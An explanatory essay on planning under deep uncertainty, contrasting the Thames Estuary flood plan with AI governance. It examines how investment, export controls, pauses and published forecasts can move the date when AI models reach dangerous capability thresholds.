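# Planning under deep uncertainty when AI developers and policies shape when dangerous capabilities arrive

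## What do robust planning methods assume about the hazard?

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for choosing long-lived plans when nobody can forecast their results with confidence. Its main users are water agencies, flood authorities and climate planners, because a reservoir or sea wall has to serve for decades in a climate that nobody can yet predict precisely. Analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures to find the conditions under which it fails, rather than asking which future is most likely. Since 2023 a few writers have proposed doing the same for advanced artificial intelligence, where the hazard is an AI model with abilities that existing safeguards cannot contain, such as skill at breaking into computer networks.

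### Deep uncertainty and robust decision making

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a paper on AI risk, reproduces the standard definition of "deep uncertainty" in full. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or decision-makers do not agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into that model, and the value of the possible outcomes. A motor insurer faces plenty of uncertainty, but little of it is deep because the insurer can estimate the odds from past claims. A planner who needs to know the sea level in 2100 faces more deep uncertainty, because climate models have long left out part of the behaviour of ice sheets, which makes the probabilities they produce less reliable.

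The older approach, which critics call "predict, then act", starts by assigning a probability to each possible future. If u(i, j) is the value of plan i in future j, and p(j) is the probability of that future, the analyst adds up p(j) × u(i, j) over all futures and recommends the plan with the highest total. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can supply p(j). The approach also creates a political difficulty, because people who dislike a plan can attack the forecast behind it and never discuss the plan, even when the plan would have worked despite a wrong forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, calls the quest for predictions "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" for problems such as climate change, and offers methods that aim at better decisions instead.

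Robust decision making (RDM) is the best known of those methods. It grew out of an argument about war games at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In April 1982, as a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND dared their colleagues to use the institute's combat simulations to forecast the coming fight. The colleagues declined, saying that the models were meant to give insight. RDM builds on that answer by using such models to find the conditions under which a plan would fail, rather than to predict what will happen.

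Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in a 2003 book, which sorts any planning problem into four parts that analysts still use. X stands for the exogenous uncertainties, the outside factors that the planner does not control. L stands for the levers, the actions the planner can take. R stands for the relationships, usually a computer model, that turn levers and outside factors into results. M stands for the measures by which the parties judge those results. Analysts draw many combinations of values for X, run each candidate plan against every combination, and look for clusters of futures in which a plan misses its goals. They then redesign the plan to cope with those clusters and test it again.

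An early RAND study of climate policy illustrates how these methods work by comparing a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. The model had thirty uncertain inputs, including the damage from warming and the speed at which firms learn about new technology from one another. The researchers used these inputs to build 1,611 futures. Each future reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their projections of mid-twenty-first-century emissions differed by as much as a factor of ten. The tax alone did best where warming did little harm and new technology spread easily. Combining the tax and subsidy did better in nearly all other futures, and where the combination came second, it did only slightly worse than the best policy.

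The researchers measured how much a plan lost by its regret, which is the gap between the plan's result in a given future and the best result any available plan achieves in that future. If u(i, j) is the result of plan i in future j, then the regret of plan i in future j is the largest value of u(k, j) over all plans k, minus u(i, j). The subtraction makes sense only if future j is the same future for every plan.

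Firms in that study's model do react to policy. They adopt clean technology faster when the government subsidises it, and their experience persuades other firms to adopt it. The researchers put this reaction in R, where the model could recalculate it for each policy. The thirty inputs in X stayed the same under every policy they tried. RDM therefore allows the world to respond to the plan, but it assumes that everything the analysts put in X is independent of L. The software doesn't check this, so the analysts have to judge it at the start, when they decide how to classify each quantity.

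### Adaptive pathways

A plan designed from the start to work in every future tends to be expensive, so many planners prefer one that changes as they learn. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Haasnoot and colleagues describe such a plan as a vision of the future, a set of short-term actions and a framework to guide later actions. Planners draw it as a map, similar to a subway map, in which each line is an action and each station is a point where they can switch to another action.

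Every action on the map has an "adaptation tipping point", at which it stops working. A wall that keeps out the water at half a metre of sea-level rise may fail its standard at a metre. Planners define this point as a condition and then use scenarios to estimate when the condition will arrive, so new scenarios change only the estimated timing. This approach came from experience in the Netherlands, where water plans had been written around particular climate scenarios and all needed revision when new scenarios appeared in 2006.

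Planners then choose a signal to monitor, such as the mean sea level, and a trigger, which is the measured value at which the next action must start. The trigger has to come before the tipping point because building takes time. If the water rises by r millimetres a year and the new defence takes L years to approve and build, the trigger must sit at least r × L millimetres below the height at which the old defence fails. At 9 millimetres a year and a lead time of thirty years, that is 27 centimetres. A trigger set too low wastes money on early building, and one set too high leaves people unprotected until the new defence is finished. Severe floods are a poor signal, even though they are the harm people care about, because they are so rare that a trend in them takes decades to show.

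The calculation is valid only if r, the rate at which the sea rises, does not depend on what the planners do. If starting the works or announcing the trigger made the water rise faster, a margin of 27 centimetres would be too small, and planners could not detect the shortfall from measurements of the past rate.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known plan of this kind protects London from North Sea flooding. Work on it began in 2002, and the Environment Agency, England's public body for flood defence, published the final version in 2012. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. The defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against storm tides.

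The project's scientists took a rise of 90 centimetres in extreme water levels by 2100 as their central case. They did not trust climate models to show the worst possible outcome, so they used expert judgement and evidence about the distant past to add a high-end case, initially 4.2 metres. New modelling of storm surges and a closer look at the evidence later reduced it to 2.7 metres, still three times the central case.

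Engineers then ordered the possible works by how far the water would have to rise before each was needed. On one pathway, they raise the smaller defences after 20 to 30 centimetres of rise. At 60 to 70 centimetres, operators begin turning the Barrier's gates past their normal closed position to hold back higher water, and at 80 to 90 centimetres the Barrier itself needs improvement. This sequence can handle a rise of about 2.3 metres. The original worst case would have required a barrage, a permanent dam with locks for ships. The pathways are the same until the rise exceeds half a metre, so London could begin work without knowing which one it would follow.

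Climate London's *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) gives specific conditions for moving to the next stage. One is an average of 50 Barrier closures a year. Another is that the water level with a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any year exceeds 6.5 metres at the Barrier, measured from the zero height on British maps. Improvements have to be complete before a threshold is reached, so the decision to make them has to come earlier.

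The Environment Agency has already changed those dates. In *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it brought the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier forward from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the choice of a long-term replacement or upgrade for the Barrier from 2050 to 2040, but kept 2070 as the date by which the chosen option must be working. The agency made this second change because it had revised its view of the lead time and wanted more time for planning and approval before construction, not because of any change in the sea.

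Seven options remain open for the Barrier. The drawback of this flexibility is that the agency needs rights to land for all seven until it chooses, in an estuary where land is scarce. Its current guidance, *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, says that new climate projections may bring the deadlines forward but will not change the required height of the defences. In its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) review, the agency describes its flexibility more broadly, saying it can switch pathway, revise its recommendations or change the delivery dates.

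All of this works because planning a barrier for London does not make the sea rise faster. Neither the 2012 plan nor the new deadlines set in 2023 affected the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. The agency can therefore test all seven options against the same set of sea-level curves and publish its thresholds years ahead without risk of bringing them closer.

### Where floods do depend on the plan

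Even for floods, the separation is only approximate. One of the seven options would let storm water spill into four areas of marsh, which would lower storm tides in the estuary. Engineers can account for that with ordinary hydraulics. The threshold of 50 closures a year is a little harder to account for, because the number of closures depends on how high a tide the agency lets upriver. Higher walls upstream mean fewer closures at the same sea level. The agency therefore has some control over one of the values it monitors, though none over sea level itself.

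The larger complication is how people respond to protection. Geographers have known since the 1940s that levees encourage development behind them. Di Baldassarre et al., in *Socio-hydrology*, a study of how societies and rivers shape each other, attribute this "levee effect" to perceived risk. A levee stops the frequent floods, so people feel safe and build closer to the river. When a rare flood overtops the levee, there is far more for it to destroy.

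An invented example shows how this can undo the benefit. Suppose a town floods once every ten years on average and each flood costs £10 million, so its expected loss is £1 million a year. A levee that lets through only one flood in a hundred years cuts that to £100,000. But if the levee encourages so much building that a flood now costs £150 million, the expected loss is £1.5 million a year, 50% more than before the levee. The outcome is usually milder. Researchers who compared a simple model with records from Bangladesh and Rome found that societies with levees tend to have a lower flood risk than those without, but suffer occasional catastrophes with much higher losses.

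Conversely, places that often flood tend to become less vulnerable over time as people adapt. *Debates-Perspectives on socio-hydrology* argues that flood risk projections are unrealistic if they leave out these two responses. The criticism is fair, and the Thames plan partly addresses it because the agency counts the people, homes and businesses in the estuary every five years.

For RDM the remedy is fairly clear. The analyst moves construction on the flood plain from X to R, so that the model calculates a different amount of property for each wall height. Rainfall and sea level stay in X, so the hazard still does not depend on the plan, although the damage now does.

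### From sea level to AI

The quantities in AI planning at first look much like those on the Thames. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are judged necessary, such as enough knowledge of biology to help an amateur make a weapon. The arrival date is when some developer first has a model above a given threshold, whether or not it releases the model. This corresponds to the year the Thames reaches a given height. Safeguards also have lead times, since securing a company's computers against foreign spies or staffing a government testing institute takes more than a week.

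Several writers have turned to these methods because of this likeness. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to borrow adaptive management from climate policy. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the standard textbook on deep uncertainty alongside Meta's safety policy. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) starts from the premise that there is no agreed path for AI up to 2030 and asks for rules that hold up in several plausible futures. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) considers how to plan when the evidence cannot pin down the date of transformative AI.

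RAND returned to the subject in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which recommends investments that are useful across scenarios and warns that many preparations may not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines. Planning for the Thames has the same lead-time problem, with a water level in place of an AI capability. The report also attributes the recent shift towards earlier forecasts partly to trends in investment in AI. Unlike a tide, that investment depends on companies' decisions, and governments can encourage or discourage it.

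A series of online posts makes the clearest attempt to fill in the four boxes for AI. It opened with *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, based on a 2022 talk in Berlin, and a 2023 sequel offered a rough list for AI governance. The table lists some of the sequel's entries alongside those for the Thames problem, sorted into the same boxes. "Effective compute" means training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system about as capable as people across most mental work.

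| Part | Thames Estuary | AI governance, as proposed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| X, outside uncertainties | Sea level, storm surges | Pace of capability gains, growth of effective compute, large developers' spending on compute |
| L, levers | Walls, barriers, flood storage | Monitoring of the chip supply, audits, licences that restrict the development of AGI |
| R, relationships | How water moves and what it damages | How developers respond to rules, how public opinion changes |
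| M, measures | Costs, benefits, environmental effects | Safety of AI systems, fairness, rate of AI progress |

In a reply to a reader, the posts' author also accepted AI timelines and the speed of the final advance as outside uncertainties to specify. Yet the levers in the right-hand column include licences meant to stop companies from building certain systems, and the measures include the rate of AI progress, which the post says policy might influence. The pace of AI therefore appears both as an outside condition and as a result of the plan. The post gives a sensible test for what belongs in X, which is that no other parameter in the model should affect it. Developers' spending on compute fails that test once licences are among the levers.

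This was only a preliminary sketch, and its author wanted to simulate developers as agents who respond to rules, which would have given the reaction a place in R. A 2026 proposal for a consultancy that would run RDM for AI think tanks has a similar gap. It treats events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as sudden shocks from outside. It does mention that AI companies might study the published model and outmanoeuvre the think tanks, but it treats this as a risk to the project, not as something to simulate. Its author knew of nobody who had done such an analysis for AI governance, so there is no finished study that shows how much harm the misfiling does.

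Suppose an analyst samples a future in which spending on compute doubles every year and AI crosses the threshold in 2028, then tests a strict licensing law in it. Because spending and the arrival date are fixed in X, the law cannot delay anything. The simulation therefore counts the law's costs but omits the delay that would lead a legislature to pass it. The same assumption can also make a policy look better than it is. A subsidy for domestic AI companies would appear to increase economic growth without bringing the threshold any closer.

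Some planners can still treat the date when dangerous capabilities arrive as given. A hospital deciding which AI tools to buy, for example, has effectively no influence over it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and should not try to restrict the pace of development. That position is coherent for a government, provided that its protective measures do not cause American companies or foreign rivals to speed up. That condition is much harder to meet for a state that controls the export of advanced chips, or for a company that pays for training runs, than for the hospital.

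## How far can investment and policy move the arrival date, and who can move it?

A developer can reach a dangerous capability threshold sooner by buying more computation or by finding training methods that need less of it. Finding those methods takes experiments, which also need computation, and developers now use their existing models to do a growing share of the research. A policy's effect on the arrival date depends on which of these sources of progress it affects. A limit on the size of training runs would do little to delay the threshold if most progress came from better methods.

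### Spending on computation

The research group Epoch AI models the first channel in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI investment and economic growth drive each other. It starts from the price of an Nvidia H100, then the leading chip for training AI, which cost about $30,000 and could perform about 3 × 10²² operations a year, or 10¹⁸ a year for each dollar. That price holds only for small purchases. When demand rises worldwide, suppliers cannot expand fast enough, and each additional chip costs more than the last. Doubling investment therefore buys less than twice the computation.

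Research lowers the price of effective compute over time. If a dollar of hardware provides H operations a year, and improved software makes each of those operations worth S effective operations, then a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars. In the model, research spending raises both H and S. Better software makes a developer's existing chips more useful as soon as the developer adopts it, whereas a better chip design helps only the buyers of new chips. If a government stops the sale of new chips, developers still have their existing stock, and the effective compute of that stock keeps growing as software improves.

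Developers can also use more computation when they run a finished model, for example by letting it work on a problem for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. In one worked example in *GATE*, using a hundred times as much computation to run a model gives it the abilities of one trained with ten times as much. This has a limit, because no amount of running time makes up for a model that is far too small. Within that limit, a developer legally barred from a larger training run might still cross a capability threshold with a model it already had.

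The simulation calculates the pace of AI from investment, so it avoids the misclassification that spoils a test of a licensing law. But a single benevolent planner makes every investment decision in it, so it cannot show one company spending more because another has moved ahead.

### Better methods, and the experiments behind them

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of recent progress came from better methods. It combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. It assumes that C = k × ln F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b measures the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed to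 reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training runs had stopped growing, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the actual pace. The sixfold figure could be anything from no improvement to fiftyfold, and the 0.3 anything from 0.1 to 0.5, mainly because k comes from only three families of four models each.

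A smaller experiment points to slower gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the methods and datasets published in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The test covered only the first stage of training, and its largest runs were tiny by commercial standards. The size of the runs matters because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many methods help little in small runs but a great deal in large ones. To the extent that this is true, growth in computation makes the methods more valuable, so a policy that slows that growth also slows the gains from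 better methods.

Developers know more than outsiders about how much computation and better methods each contribute to AI progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders also overestimate other companies' computation, calculations like the one by Ho and colleagues attribute to computation some gains that came from better methods. Kaplan still called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

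That dependence is the subject of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training computation and A is the efficiency of the methods.
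2. A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the computation spent on experiments and λ and β are positive constants. The β allows for ideas becoming harder to find.
3. After an adjustment period, which they put at months, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If E and C grow in step, the growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of computation, and halving one halves the other.

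The effect is slightly smaller when the authors account for human researchers. With the growth of OpenAI's staff added to the formula, halving the growth of computation cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% rather than 50%. The evidence for the underlying relationship comes from two families of openly available models, in which the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. The authors do not consider this evidence decisive, partly because the line flattens near the top.

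They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. Reaching 80% reliability would take seven years longer than on that trend. These dates are already obsolete because the calculation started from a doubling time of seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that those of public models reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

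The proportionality could still hold, and it conflicts with the estimate by Ho and colleagues less than it appears to. Their "little over half" is the pace that remains when training runs stop growing but laboratories keep adding computation for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues model slower growth in both, and in one version of their calculation training accounts for only a tenth of a developer's research computation. A cap on the largest training runs would not restrict the other nine-tenths, but a shortage of chips would affect all research computation, so it should delay arrival by more.

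### AI that speeds up AI research

The formula does not account for AI models that do research themselves. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result holds only until such models can drive progress without ever-increasing computation. If that happens, slowing the growth of computation will have less and less effect.

Some of this acceleration has probably begun. In late 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on its research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot properly check the second finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most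 informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

A blogger offers a competing explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That was before AI agents could have helped much with research. Anthropic's pace doubled once, in late 2025. If the same change in training reached Anthropic later, it would explain the company's acceleration without any AI assistance in research. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the training change caused OpenAI's doubling and AI assistance caused Anthropic's.

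Other measurements show that the gains are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one programming test, which allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November evaluation, staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing a good experiment takes the same kind of judgement as designing a useful evaluation. If models remain weaker at this than at coding, people and computation will continue to limit the pace of research for a while.

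### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a dangerous capability requires 100 times today's effective compute, and that computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year and reaches the threshold in ln 100 / ln 9, or about 2.1 years.

Suppose a tax halves the logarithmic growth rate of computation, so that computation grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year. Arrival takes 2.8 years if algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and 4.2 years if their logarithmic rate of progress also halves because researchers have fewer chips for experiments. The last two rows of the table assume that AI researchers have already doubled the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress without needing extra chips.

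| Invented case | Yearly growth of computation | Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 3 times | 3 times | 2.1 |
| Tax, algorithms unaffected | 1.7 times | 3 times | 2.8 |
| Tax, algorithms slow equally | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 4.2 |
| No policy, AI speeds up research | 3 times | 9 times | 1.4 |
| Tax, AI speeds up research | 1.7 times | 9 times | 1.7 |

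The same tax delays arrival by about two years in one case and less than four months in another. A government cannot predict the delay from the size of the tax alone. It would also need to know how much algorithmic progress depends on experimental computation, and the best evidence on that is either limited or confidential.

This suggests that a planner who uses robust decision making can treat the strength of the link between computation and algorithms as an outside uncertainty, because a tax does not change it, and try many values for it. The planner then has to use the model to calculate the arrival date separately for each policy.

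### Does a pause only store up progress?

A common argument against pausing AI development uses the same arithmetic. Suppose that every developer stops training new models and researching better algorithms for a year, while factories keep adding chips at the old rate. When work resumes, developers have three times as many chips and the same algorithms. Effective compute t years after the pause begins is 3^t × 3^(t−1) times its starting value. It reaches 100 times that value after 2.6 years instead of 2.1, so a one-year pause delays arrival by only half a year.

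The unused stock of chips, which writers on AI call an "overhang", shortens the delay and makes the restart more abrupt. In this example, effective compute would normally take half a year to triple, but after the pause developers could triple it as quickly as they could complete a large training run. There might then be too little time to adjust safeguards designed for gradual progress.

The weakest step is the assumption that chips keep accumulating. A developer barred from training new models has less reason to buy more chips, though purchases would probably not stop, because customers still need chips to run existing models. If the logarithmic growth of the stock halved during the pause, the delay in the example would be nine months, and if the stock stopped growing, the delay would be the full year. Developers could not easily make up the lost purchases afterwards because, as *GATE* assumes,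 rapid expansion raises the price of each chip.

Developers also can't use three times as many chips efficiently on the first day after the pause. If some methods work well only at large scale, researchers have to find and fix problems with those methods at that scale, which they couldn't do during the pause. This would lengthen the delay further, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

A looser pause would bar developers from training large models but let them continue research. Chips and better methods would both accumulate in the meantime, so in the simple example, a one-year pause that ends before the original arrival date causes no delay. In practice it would cause some delay, because experiments require some training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar concern from Anthropic that, under a limit on the first stage of training, laboratories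 could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

OpenAI's recent history may contain an overhang. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the "pretraining loss" of OpenAI's models since 2022, measured on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers train it to carry out tasks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

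A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) thinks stored-up progress explains most of this. In the commenter's account, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. Once the company solved its technical problems, it could apply two years of research and use the spare chips within a few months. The commenter offers this as the default explanation, without claiming certainty. It also fits Mowshowitz's observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

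Another possible explanation is that AI assistance improved pretraining directly. Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesise that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

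Even if the overhang was real, only pretraining stood still. OpenAI's models improved greatly during those two years because the company put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked for the same effect in models that anyone can download. At a fixed pretraining loss, their capability rose about 52% as fast as the frontier for such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. When developers can no longer improve models in one way, they can move money and people into another, and a planner who ignores this will overestimate the delay.

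### What policy has done so far

Controls on chip exports are the most substantial attempt to slow AI development through policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip that met the limits, and the government banned sales of that too a year later. The rules have changed several times since. In April 2025, for example, the government blocked sales of another less powerful chip, the H20, then agreed in July to allow them.

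The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows why people disagree about the results of the export controls. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. Critics of the controls took the model's quality as proof that the controls had failed, or had even encouraged Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. But DeepSeek relied on chips that Nvidia had been able to sell to China during the first year of the controls, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls evidently held DeepSeek back. We don't know how much further ahead Chinese developers would be without them, because we can't observe what would have happened in China if chip sales had not been restricted.

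The arrival date depends on when the first developer anywhere crosses the threshold. As long as that developer is American, export controls that slow its Chinese rivals do not directly delay arrival. They could bring it forward if chips that would have gone to China go to the leading American companies instead. The controls may still serve their stated purpose of preserving an American lead. But a planner who counts them as a way to gain time for safeguards would need to show that they also slow the leader, perhaps by reducing its fear of being overtaken.

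The US government intervened much more directly against an American company on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis of the episode in the online legal journal *Lawfare*. The order restricted who could use the models for nineteen days, but it did not change the arrival date of their capabilities, because Anthropic had already trained them. A model withdrawn from customers also stays on the developer's own computers, where it may still help with research or be stolen.

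An order of this kind might delay later capabilities, because it cuts the developer's revenue while it lasts, and investors who expect more such orders may provide less money for the next model. Nineteen days is probably too short for either effect to show against the industry's growth. A government that wants to delay the crossing of a threshold has to act earlier, on chips, electricity, money or permission to train, because once a model has crossed it, the government can only restrict access.

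### Who can move the date

A leading developer can delay arrival by stopping or slowing its own work. If no other developer changes course, the delay lasts only until the next one reaches the threshold, and the closest followers are months behind. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers, which implies that a leader can also move the date through what it publishes.

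A follower that stops has no direct effect on the arrival date, since someone else was going to get there first, though it may have an indirect one. The follower's researchers publish methods that others use, other companies can learn from any model it releases for download, and its presence may push the leader to hurry. These effects are hard to measure, but a follower cannot assume that they are zero.

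A large state can slow or speed up all the developers in its territory at once. The United States has the most influence because it hosts the leading developers, and its export rules apply to foreign factories that depend on American technology. It can also bring arrival forward by subsidising data centres or approving power stations faster. China has similar power over its own companies, but that power has a limited effect on the arrival date while those companies are behind the frontier.

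Most small states cannot affect the date by regulating developers, because no frontier developer works there. A few can influence it through the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. If the Netherlands or Taiwan restricted supply to everyone, it could slow even the leading developers, but it would greatly harm itself and face heavy pressure from its allies. A small state without such an industry can reasonably take the date as given and concentrate on preparing for it. So can a hospital, because cancelling its AI subscription would cost the developer a negligible part of its revenue.

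### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned a defense that developers sometimes give for their work, that a technology this valuable will arrive whatever they do. She listed technologies that people have slowed or left alone despite strong reasons to pursue them, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. Grace found the genetic modification of humans especially telling because many countries had barely pursued it, even though it might have made them more competitive and they had no agreement to hold back.

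Grace's list disproves the idea that people always build whatever is useful. It does not show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace looked for cases of restraint and did not count the failures. The rewards also differ from those of AI. Nobody was going to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by cloning children, and many people found the idea repellent, whereas AI products already have more than a billion users.

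The cases also succeeded in different ways. Biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed under safety rules the following year. The pause gave them time and better precautions but did not prevent the technology. Treaties and diplomatic pressure have kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, far below the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. But non-proliferation slowed later countries and did not delay the first bomb, so it is more like today's export controls than a delay in arrival.

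Human genetic modification comes closest to the kind of restraint needed to delay arrival, but it also shows how easily one exception can end a delay. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court imprisoned him and the practice did not spread, but by the definition used for AI thresholds, the technology had already arrived. The twins' birth did not endanger the public, but the definition is strict because a single AI model with dangerous abilities could cause widespread harm or leak to people who would misuse it.

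Exceptions are less likely in frontier AI because they are harder to hide. He needed a laboratory and a few colleagues, while training a frontier model takes large data centres that governments can find. This advantage fades as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that now requires a very large data centre would need about 1/216 as much computation in three years. Limits that cover only large training runs would therefore have to be tightened continually, unless research were slowed as well.

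The inevitability argument also combines the claim that somebody will eventually build the technology, which may well be true, with the claim that the speaker's own decision does not affect when that happens. A developer with a four-month lead could accept the first claim and still delay arrival by up to four months. The value of that delay depends on how others use it. Four months could be enough to finish securing a company's computers, but probably not to create a new regulator.

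Each developer's influence looks smaller still when its planners consider it alone. Suppose five developers expect to cross a threshold in 24, 26, 27, 30 and 33 months. If only the first gives up, arrival moves to month 26. If only one of the others gives up, arrival does not move. The five separate effects add up to two months. But if all five stop for a year, and the supply of chips also stops growing, arrival moves by twelve months. Each developer can accurately say that its own decision changes little or nothing, although the date depends entirely on what the five do together.

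Customers and investors are in the same position. One hospital's subscription does not pay for a training run, but the combined revenue from hospitals, banks and households does, as does money from investors who expect that revenue to grow. Each of these organisations can reasonably treat the arrival date as fixed in its own plan. But a government would be wrong to conclude that policy cannot change the date just because all their plans assume the same one.

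RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. The scenario has to match the decision that the forecast will inform. A company considering a pause on its own needs a forecast of what happens if it alone pauses, whereas a government that can license every developer in its territory needs a forecast of what happens if they all pause.

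## How does publishing a forecast change what it forecasts?

A published forecast of when powerful AI will arrive can change the arrival date. Investors who expect powerful AI soon have a reason to fund it now, which can bring the date forward. A government that expects the same thing may restrict development and push the date back. This influence of a forecast or plan on its own subject is called reflexivity, and social scientists had worked out much of its logic by the 1950s.

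### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates the idea with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

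Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false and becomes true because of how people react to it. In a footnote, he called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", though most writers now call it self-defeating. For example, a radio warning about a traffic jam on the main road may lead so many drivers to take another route that the jam never forms.

Merton also noticed that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy can cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. If a forecaster predicts that an AI model will cross a dangerous capability threshold in 2028 and one does, we cannot tell from the match whether the forecaster read the trend correctly or helped to create it.

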